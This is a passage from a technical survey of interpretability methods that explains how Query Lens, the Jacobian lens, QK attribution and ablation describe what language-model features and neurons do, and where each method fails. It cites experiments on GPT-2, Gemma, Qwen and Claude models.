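Query Lens scores highest in every column, but a score of 15.2% means it found about four of the 25 tokens. The margins of error are about 0.7 points for GPT-2 and 1 point for the other models, so its lead over TokenChange is clear only in GPT-2. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen, its margin of error also overlaps with that of vocabulary projection. Query Lens has the advantage of needing no clamp setting, whereas the best setting for TokenChange differed between models.

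Zero-out may do badly because removing a feature that is already inactive on the reference texts changes nothing. The tuned lens is trained to bring whole stream vectors closer to the model's final predictions, and it brings them 42 to 79% closer than plain projection does. Lee and colleagues suggest that this improvement does not carry over to single features, because the lens's matrix is trained on stream vectors that are sums of many active features, and a single feature's vector looks quite different.

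Averaging over layers also hides the main pattern. The next table gives output scores by layer for a smaller SAE on Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers. The first-order version keeps only the direct route and the routes through a single later module.

| Method | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | 1.0 | 3.8 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| First-order version | 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
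| Full Query Lens | 4.6 | 7.2 | 16.1 | 15.6 |

At layer 7, following a feature's effect through the later layers finds more than four times as many of the promoted tokens as plain projection does. The match is still only 4.6%, so a person who wrote a description from that list would be working mostly from tokens that steering does not promote. At layer 22, plain projection finds more of the promoted tokens.

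Lee and colleagues explain the reversal as a trade-off. Each factor in the long product depends on the context, so multiplying more of them makes the result vary more across contexts. Near the end of the network, the indirect effects are too small to justify the added noise. The longer routes add variation without improving the score at any of the four layers. The best method also differs between features in the same layer. Picking the best of the three methods for each feature would have added 1.3 to 3.2 points, but this requires knowing the steering results in advance.

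Query Lens helps more with transcoders, which are dictionaries like SAEs but trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output. For transcoder features in Qwen-3-4B, vocabulary projection scored 1.3% and Query Lens scored 6.9%, though TokenChange scored slightly higher at 7.5%. The gains do not generally seem to grow with model size. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest model with a residual-stream SAE, Query Lens raised the score only from 2.8% to 3.5% with the wider of two dictionaries.

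The key variant has a clearer advantage on an input score like that of Arad and colleagues, which measures the share of a feature's peak tokens that appear in the list. In GPT-2 Small, the key variant scored 39%, while comparing the reading direction directly with the embeddings scored 8%. In the three newer models, the key variant scored 14 to 22%, and the direct comparison scored less than 2%.

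Lists from Query Lens also look more coherent. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, rated each list from 0 to 10 for how closely it kept to one theme. Value lists in Qwen averaged 7.0 with Query Lens, compared with 5.1 with vocabulary projection. But a coherent list can describe what a feature detects rather than how it affects the output, as many did for Gemma's early layers. In GPT-2 Small, the value lists contained 26% of the peak tokens from the input, so their coherence is weak evidence about output.

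### What each later layer responds to

The terms of the product also show how a single later layer responds to a feature. Lee and colleagues treat the feature's vector v as a query to layer k, and Jₖv, the change in what the layer writes, as the layer's response. Different layers respond differently to the same vector. The proposed explanation, called the Subspace Channel Hypothesis, is that each layer reads features through its own low-dimensional part of the stream, or channel. A feature could then have a strong effect through one layer and almost none through neighbouring layers.

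They tested the hypothesis on GPT-2 Small with 1,000 features from each source layer. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, they computed the responses and fitted a matrix W, restricted to 64 of 768 dimensions, that predicts the response from the feature's vector. On features not used in the fitting, these matrices accounted for about 57% of the responses' squared size.

Lee and colleagues then compared the matrices' column spaces, using an overlap measure that is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Pairs of matrices with the same later layer had an average overlap of 0.57, regardless of their source layers. Pairs with different later layers averaged 0.15, and the overlap fell as the later layers grew further apart. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about 64/768, or 0.08.

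The gap is large, but the measure compares the column spaces of W, which contain the responses each layer writes, and not the row spaces, which contain the directions each layer reads. The result therefore shows that each layer tends to write into its own part of the stream. It remains plausible that layers also read from separate channels, but the evidence for that is less direct.

### The Jacobian lens

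Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the same kind of derivative but average it into one matrix per layer. Let h be the stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. Their Jacobian lens uses

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text, over all positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. To read a stream vector, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

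lens(h) = softmax(Uᵀ norm(J_ℓ h))

The Jacobian lens can be applied to a feature's vector v in place of h. Multiplying v by each context's Jacobian and averaging the results gives the same answer as averaging the Jacobians first and then multiplying by v. For a single feature, the important difference from Query Lens is therefore which positions each method covers. The equations of Query Lens follow a vector to the end of the network at its own position. The Jacobian lens also includes effects that attention carries to later positions, so it can attribute words to a feature even when the model writes them some time later.

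Gurnee and colleagues mostly use the lens to read whole stream vectors. In one example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" at the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of the word. The intermediate results never appeared in the model's output.

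The tuned lens reportedly tends to skip intermediate steps and list the output instead, as it is trained to do. Vocabulary projection agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers. In earlier layers, it captures much of the same content, but less reliably.

The Jacobian lens is not much help with the earliest features, because its lists are noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the lens is most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also notes that the lens, like vocabulary projection, works token by token, so a concept that needs several tokens has no entry of its own in the basic version.

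The lens also can't describe most of a stream vector. Each row of UᵀJ_ℓ is a direction that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues approximated stream vectors as sums of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. These sums accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer.

That small part strongly influences which word the model names. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's vector into a part made of 16 lens directions, which held about 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the first part with another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder, rescaled to the same size. However, naming a single word is the task that suits the lens best, because its directions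 come from effects on single words.

Other effects on the output can be missing from the lists. When the model continued a passage set in the past, it kept to the past tense, but the word "past" did not appear in the lens. It appeared only when the question asked when the events took place. A feature that keeps verbs in the past tense could therefore steadily affect the output while the lens shows nothing that describes this effect.

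### What the averaged matrix approximates

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examine when an average of Jacobians is a good summary of the later layers. Let f(h) be the average final-layer vector, over the current and later positions, that results from the stream vector h. The later layers are not linear, but some matrix W* gives the best straight-line prediction of f(h) from h across the data. Least squares gives it as

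W* = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for a matrix of covariances. The Jacobian lens instead uses E[J], the average of the local slopes. Integration by parts connects the two. If s(h) is the gradient of the log of h's probability density, then

E[J] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ]

For Gaussian (bell-curve) data with mean μ, s(h) equals −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this gives E[J] = W*. For other data, s(h) has an additional term, so E[J] and W* can differ.

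The average slope of a function can differ greatly from the slope of the straight line that best fits it. Suppose h is always close to 0 or close to 2, equally often, and f is flat near both values but rises from 0 to 1 between them. The average slope over the data is zero, but the best straight line has a slope of about one half. SAE features are usually off and occasionally clearly on, so their activations are distributed more like h than like a bell curve.

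Even W* cannot reproduce a curve, which adds a further error. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink closer to the output, and they suggest that the larger errors in early layers are one reason the lists there are unreadable. But W* may not be the right standard. Gurnee and colleagues chose derivatives because they wanted the effect of changing a vector, whereas a least-squares fit reflects what tends to occur together in the data. The two matrices summarise the later layers differently, so a difference between them does not necessarily mean the derivative is wrong.

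Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of the Jacobian between each source position and each position at or after it. A few pairs made up most of the total, especially in deep layers, and so dominate the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to its neighbours. Others involve a few special positions that affect many later ones or respond to many earlier ones. Although the lens averages over the whole future of a text, its lists are therefore weighted towards the next few tokens and these special positions.

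Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs improved the lens somewhat. Yan and colleagues used prompts with known intermediate concepts and counted the combinations of layer and position where one of those concepts appeared among the top ten tokens. This raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. Keeping only the largest pairs did not help with questions that need several steps of reasoning. The results come from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

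### The influence of the fitting texts

Any averaged matrix also depends on the texts used to compute it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses on different collections of text and used them to read the same stream vectors. When Qwen3.5-9B was given a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English text listed "London" first, and a lens fitted on Chinese text listed the Chinese word for London.

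The next table gives the percentage of 80 prompts on which two lenses for Ministral-3-8B ranked different tokens first. He et al. fitted each lens on 100 texts.

| Fitting texts | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Two sets of English | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two sets of Chinese | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Random differences between samples are too small to explain the disagreement between languages. Using 300 texts per lens on Qwen made little difference. English and German lenses also disagreed, on up to 87% of prompts at one layer. The stability that Lee and colleagues found across samples of The Pile resembles the agreement within one language, so it is weak evidence that lists from different kinds of text would agree.

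Lenses can give different top tokens for the same concept, as the London example shows. To check how often this happens, He and colleagues broke the unembedding's token vectors into shared features and found the feature that contributed most to each lens's top token. When the top tokens differed, this feature was the same in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. Changing the fitting text therefore often changes only the word for a concept, but this doesn't explain a large share of the disagreements.

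He and colleagues tested whole stream vectors, but the lens multiplies a single feature's vector by the same matrix, so the word lists it produces for features probably also depend on the text used to fit it. A description should avoid claims that depend on the specific words listed, such as "promotes English city names", unless lenses fitted on other text support them.

### Thresholds, saturation and averages

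Query Lens and the Jacobian lens rely on derivatives, which describe only very small changes. A later neuron just below its threshold barely responds to a tiny increase in a feature, but the feature at its normal strength could push the neuron well past the threshold. In the toy model, if the reference texts contain no open bracket, the derivative is zero in both code and prose, even though turning on the bracket feature adds 2 to one of the tokens. Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so such a derivative is small instead of exactly zero.

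Saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect, causes the opposite problem. Suppose a feature makes an attention head put a weight of p on one position. The weight changes with its underlying score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. When p is 0.99, a small change to the feature would do almost nothing, even if removing the feature would shift the head's attention to other positions.

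These errors probably do not explain most of the low scores in the steering test. TokenChange uses large changes and the real later layers, so it avoids the error of the straight-line approximation, but it did no better than Query Lens on the SAE features. Differences between contexts affect both methods, because each produces one list for all contexts.

Averaging also affects which tokens reach the list. Suppose a feature strongly promotes one token in one context in a hundred, with a derivative of 4, and has no effect on it in the rest. The token's average derivative is 0.04, so it would rank below a token that the feature promotes only weakly, with a derivative of 0.05, in every context.

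Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts to separate a vector's general tendency to make the model produce a word from its use in one particular context. Their experiments show that context can still matter a lot. They added the lens direction for "lightning" to the stream while the model read a message saying that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. The model wrote "lightning" when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, but not earlier. On its own, the description "promotes the word 'lightning'" would be wrong about most of that reply, and the list of tokens would not reveal the error.

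## Features that act by directing attention

Some features affect the output mainly by changing where a later attention head gets its information. The tokens the head then copies become more likely, so the effect depends more on the surrounding text than on the feature's own vector. Liu and Deng found that features suited to this role are most common in the middle layers, where token lists are least useful.

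### How a feature changes an attention score

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector q from the residual stream. It also computes a key vector k at every position it can copy from, which means the current position and all earlier ones. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by a constant:

score = q · k / √d = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) / √d

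Here x_q and x_k are the stream vectors at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are two of the head's matrices, and d is the number of entries in the query. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight. It uses two other matrices to copy information from all positions in proportion to their weights. Researchers call the matrices that set the scores the QK circuit and those that do the copying the OV circuit.

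Replacing each stream vector with an SAE's sum of features gives one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) / √d, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position. A pair contributes only if both features are active, much as each neuron in the toy model needed two inputs.

Suppose a story mentions Paris and Rome, and an attention head at the last position can copy either name. The head raises each name's logit by 4 times the name's attention weight. When both attention scores are 0, each name gets a weight of 0.5 and its logit rises by 2. Now suppose a feature at the last position represents that the text is about to name the hero's birthplace, and another feature marks "Paris" as that place. If the two features together add 3 to the attention score for "Paris", the weights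 become 0.95 for "Paris" and 0.05 for "Rome". The head then adds 3.8 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.2 to that of "Rome".

The birthplace feature raised "Paris" by 1.8 and lowered "Rome" by 1.8. In a story about Lima and Oslo, it would do the same to those names, and in a text with no birthplace it would do nothing through this head. No single list of tokens fits all three texts, so neither vocabulary projection nor TokenChange can describe the feature. The description "makes this head attend to the hero's birthplace" is true for any text that gives the hero's birthplace. To predict a token from this description, we also need to know what is at that position and what the head copies from it.

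The token that such a feature affects can have little to do with what the feature represents. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The feature pair that contributes most to the attention score is a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, so the query-side feature, which represents a sound, promotes a line break.

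### Neurons that switch a head off

Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. It can come close by attending to the first token of the text, if it copies very little from there. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found neurons that switch heads on or off by changing how much they attend to that token. The researchers were looking for neurons that play the same role in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, and they found this type by studying how neurons' weights align with those of later components.

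Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues used path ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution along one route, here the route into a particular attention head, and leaves its other routes intact. They measured how much the head attended to the first token and the length of the vector it wrote. The neurons controlled how much the head attended to the first token, which in turn controlled the size of the head's output.

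If the Paris example also had a first token with a score of 0 and nothing to copy, the weight on Paris would be 0.91 and the head would add 3.6 to its logit. If a neuron then raised the first token's score to 5, the weight on Paris would fall to 0.12 and the head would add only 0.5. Someone looking at this text alone might describe the neuron as suppressing "Paris". In another text, the neuron would suppress whatever the head was about to copy. If the head was instead lowering the logit of a wrong answer, the neuron would make that answer more likely by weakening the head's effect.

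### What tracing with fixed attention leaves out

Ablation captures these effects, but many methods for tracing effects from one feature to another omit them. These methods hold the attention weights constant at their values from the original run, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP. The software implementation usually uses a stop-gradient, which ignores a quantity's dependence on its inputs when computing derivatives. With the weights fixed, a head is a linear map, so the effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate and add up.

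In the Paris example, fixing the attention weights at 0.95 and 0.05 attributes the whole 3.8 to the features that carry the name "Paris". It attributes nothing to the birthplace feature or the marker on "Paris", even though removing either one would lower the logit by 1.8. The trace correctly shows what the head copied and from where, but not why the head attended to that position.

This was a serious gap in the attribution graphs that Anthropic's researchers first published. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) return to a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it left out the interesting part, which is how the model picked out that word. Kamath and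 colleagues write that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

Holding attention fixed is still common. *Circuit Tracer*, a widely used tool for building such graphs, replaces a model's MLP layers with interpretable features but keeps its original attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that the resulting circuit may cover only part of the mechanism. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same software and also holds attention fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the equivalent in a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise step by step.

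The omission can also make a correct graph look wrong, or an incomplete one look complete, when researchers test it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) grouped features from graphs built with attention fixed, then swapped the groups between prompts while attention was free to change. Some swaps did not have the predicted effect, and the paper gives this difference in attention as a plausible cause of some of the failures.

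### Tracing attention back to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms of the attention score directly, using a method they call QK attribution. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, substitute the features into the score's formula, and rank the feature pairs by the size of their contributions. They also include terms for the SAE's constant offset and for the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reproduce, so the terms add up to the full score.

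A large contribution to a score matters only if the head does something relevant with the attention. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, head h contributes

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · attention_h(pₛ, pₜ)

where O_h and V_h are the head's copying matrices and the last factor is its attention weight between the two positions. They call this number a head loading. Limiting edges to adjacent layers avoids having to follow the many routes through several layers of heads. The cost is that edges passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt in question.

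In their most detailed case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from features on the word "banana". These inputs differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

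One group of heads, the concordance heads, carried the inputs in the yellow case, and another group, the discordance heads, carried them in the red case. QK attribution showed that this happened because pairing a "yellow" feature on the query side with a "banana" feature on the key side raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. Pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse.

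To test this, Kamath and colleagues kept the question about yellow but amplified one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one such head also changed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No", which may mean that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement.

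The "yellow" feature is better described as "makes the concordance heads attend to things that are yellow" than as "promotes 'Yes'". It helps produce "Yes" here, but if the question were about a strawberry, it would presumably help produce "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, through a feature for numbers five apart, so they seem to check more than color. Kamath and colleagues say that more work is needed to find out how broad their role is.

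Even a correct description of this kind simplifies the mechanism. In the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues made the model predict generic names for aunts by removing a "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key side, but they had to remove it from the inputs of roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. Several independent feature pairs can also make a single head attend to the same word. When the aunt is called Mary Sue, the feature for "Mary" pairs with one for "token after 'Mary'", and features for names of aunts and uncles pair with each other, so an explanation that included only one pair would be incomplete.

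The main limit of QK attribution is that it explains attention scores, while the head's behaviour depends on attention weights. A position can gain weight because the scores of other positions fall, so explaining why a head attended to one word may require explaining why it did not attend to the others. The calculation produces negative terms for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have to find the important ones by hand. Many models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, which adds information that no feature in the stream contains. In a multiple-choice example, the part of the stream that the SAEs could not reproduce hid how the model had recognised the correct answer.

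In 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University extended circuit tracing by giving attention its own nodes in the graph. Its Complete Replacement Models replace both the attention layers and the MLP layers with sparse units. Each attention unit has a list of the query features, key features and query-key pairs that contribute most to where it attends. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, could now build these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. An earlier trial in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) recovered a circuit for repeating earlier text in a two-layer model, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

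Another approach is to retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further until most of its attention weights are zero, then traces which features affect the remaining queries and keys. Accounting for 90% of the total attribution required 16.1 times as many pairs of positions in ordinary GPT-2 as in the retrained model. The descriptions would apply to the retrained model, which may use its features somewhat differently from the original.

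### Finding what queries and keys match on

QK attribution can only be as good as the SAE features it starts from. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work without a dictionary. They choose a property, such as belonging to a category, and collect query and key vectors from cases where the property matches and cases where it does not. For each group they average the matrix q kᵀ, which holds the product of every query entry with every key entry, and then subtract:

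ΔC = average of q kᵀ (match) − average of q kᵀ (no match)

If the cases are otherwise the same, the other contributions cancel and ΔC contains only what the head matches on. A singular value decomposition then splits ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of strength. The rank is the number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size, which is roughly how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

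In a first test on small attention heads trained to match two artificial properties of known rank, the method recovered the right ranks when the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When the head had too few, it squeezed the properties into overlapping dimensions and the estimates were inaccurate.

The same study also covered heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick items of a requested category out of a list. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) occupied a single direction (rank 1), although queries in this model have 128 dimensions. Swapping the category parts of two items' keys, such as a fruit's and an animal's, moved much of the attention to the other item, far more than swapping a random five-dimensional part did. Some attention stayed where it was, which suggests that the heads also match on something else.

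Binding, or keeping track of which things go together, took more dimensions. The prompts contained nine statements such as "the jam is in box Z" and asked which box held one of the items. A head could find the right box by order (if the jam came second, it attended to the second box) or by the item's identity. The part of the query and key spaces that encoded order usually had rank 2 or 3, and the part that encoded identity had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

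These subspaces describe directions inside a head, and Lee, Belinkov and colleagues did not use them to label SAE features. But multiplying a feature's vector by W_Q or W_K would show whether it falls in one of them. A feature in the query subspace for fruit could then be described as "makes this head attend to fruit", whichever fruits are in the text. The method can only find properties that researchers think to test, and their definition of a property may not match how the model represents it. In the artificial task, for example, heads with spare capacity split each property into smaller independent parts.

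### How well "attends to X" holds up

A description based on a few prompts can give the wrong range of inputs. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the second part of a year to the first (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776"). QK attribution paired a feature for "1" with features for the three remaining digits, which suggested that the head did this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The head also links the parts of long words and attends from one line break to another, so "makes the head attend to the start of the year" describes only one of at least three behaviors.

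A description based on which features resemble each other can also get the direction of an effect backwards. This would happen with another head, which attends between places and people but tends to favor unrelated ones. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, although one of the five is elsewhere. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, a country's vector is somewhat similar to those of its cities (an average cosine of 0.17), but the head's matrices reverse this, and the cosine between queries and keys is −0.47.

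The same head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features into the stream at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected of a head that attends little between places that belong together. Substituting each of the 51 other African countries gave a median attention of 0.27. The description "draws this head's attention from countries other than Zambia" is therefore right about the direction of the effect for most of them, but the strength varies widely between countries.

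## Components whose removal changes little

Ablation captures the effects on attention that many tracing methods omit, but it can still show an effect near zero for a component that matters. The component may change the model's confidence rather than which token it ranks first. Later layers may compensate for the loss, or another component may produce the same effect on its own. The right description differs between these cases, and sometimes "does little" is accurate.

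### Confidence without a change of ranking

A few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 have unusually large output weights, but the unembedding turns their output into only small changes in the logits. Training penalises large weights, so neurons that keep them are probably useful for something. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues called them entropy neurons because activating them changed the entropy of the model's predictions more than activating other neurons did. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly across tokens.

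*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a neuron can affect the logits by writing in a direction that the unembedding does not read. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. When the neuron adds a large vector in the unread direction, the residual stream vector gets longer, so the division shrinks the rest of it, including the parts that set the logits.

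Suppose the final vector has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The new length is √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, so every logit shrinks to 10/12.5 = 0.8 of its old value. If only two tokens have a real chance and their logits differ by 5, the gap shrinks to 4 and the top token's probability falls from 0.993 to 0.982, but the ranking stays the same.

The model's loss on a token is minus the log of the probability it gave to the correct token. In this example, the neuron raises the loss by about 0.01 when the top token is right and lowers it by about 0.99 when the other token is right. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 1.1% of such cases. At exactly that rate, the average loss would not change, even though the neuron altered every prediction.

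Stolfo and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss. They set one neuron at a time to its mean activation, over 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen at its original value. The difference between the two results shows how much of the effect passes through the rescaling. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases.

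The weights fit this explanation. A singular value decomposition of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix ranks 768 directions in the residual stream by how much the matrix scales them, and the scaling drops almost to zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the few directions after that.

Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in other model families. The rescaling accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. It would therefore be too strong to say that the neurons in those two families only change confidence.

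Stolfo and colleagues tested one GPT-2 neuron on sequences in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse and confident mistakes less confident. An accurate description would be "lowers the model's confidence in whatever it was about to predict, especially in repeated text".

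Neither standard token list would lead to this description. Vocabulary projection would return nearly random tokens, because the neuron's vector has little effect through the unembedding. TokenChange includes the rescaling, but shrinking the logits lowers the highest ones most, so it would probably list common words as suppressed. Ignoring the rescaling because it doesn't change the tokens' ranking would also fail here, since the rescaling is most of the neuron's effect.

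Other neurons change confidence directly. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. One of these in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet it brings the model's predictions closer to the tokens' overall frequencies, probably because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Describing this neuron as promoting rare tokens is accurate for its effect on the logits but leaves out that it makes the predictions less confident.

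### Weak activations and token odds

Turning logits into probabilities can also hide a feature that is only weakly active. A feature's direct contribution to a logit is proportional to its activation, but the odds between two tokens depend exponentially on the gap between their logits:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(logit A − logit B)

If a feature with activation a adds ca to the log-odds of token A, it multiplies the odds by exp(ca). Suppose it triples the odds at an activation of 1. At an activation of 5 it multiplies them by 3⁵ = 243, and at 0.1 by only about 1.12. Someone who looked mainly at weak activations would see little change in the model's predictions, even though the feature raises the odds of token A every time.

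An accurate description of such a feature is that it promotes token A when strongly active and does little when weakly active. This arithmetic covers only the direct effect, with the rescaling held fixed. An early feature acts mostly through later layers, where a threshold can make its effect rise suddenly or keep it from rising at all.

### Compensation by later layers

When later layers compensate for a missing component, the logit falls by less than the component's direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation on 1,209 factual prompts by removing a layer and adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. The later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit around the middle of the network. The linear relation between direct effect and compensation was strongest at attention layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance.

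McGrath and colleagues found that other components compensate for a removed one even in a model trained without dropout. Earlier work had suggested that dropout causes this compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could train the rest to work without them.

Whole layers are large, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with what it had written on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

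self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect of the head)

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For each head, Rushing and Nanda averaged this over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect.

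Part of the repair comes from the same rescaling that entropy neurons use. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no later layer responds, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

If a correct token has a logit of 12, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. The drop is just over half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

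Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The raw percentages were too extreme to average, so they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they treat the resulting figure more as a sign that the effect exists than as a measurement. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens tested when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

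Two suggested ways to reduce false repair during ablation are to freeze the normalization divisor and to replace activations with values other than zero. Freezing the divisor removes its contribution to false repair but would also hide most of an entropy neuron's effect, so it is worth running the ablation with and without freezing. Zeros are less artificial for an SAE feature than for an attention head, because the feature is off most of the time.

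### Backup and erasure

The rest of the repair comes from later components that change their output. McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show two ways this can happen, and in both, ablating the earlier component leaves the logit unchanged. In the first, the earlier component adds 1 to the logit and a later one subtracts 1 in response, so the total is 0 with or without the earlier component. In the second, the earlier component adds 1, and the later one adds 1 only when the earlier one is missing, so the total is always 1.

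In the circuit with erasure, the component is correctly described as "does little to this token", because it changes nothing in the ordinary run. "Promotes this token" is correct in the circuit with a backup, but the description should add that the model would still promote the token without the component. The direct effects of later components show which circuit is present. Removing the component makes a negative contribution from later components disappear if there is erasure, or a positive one appear if there is a backup.

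In real cases, later components often cancel only part of an earlier component's effect. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x. Ablating the first component correctly measures the small net effect of 0.3x, while vocabulary projection would show the full x.

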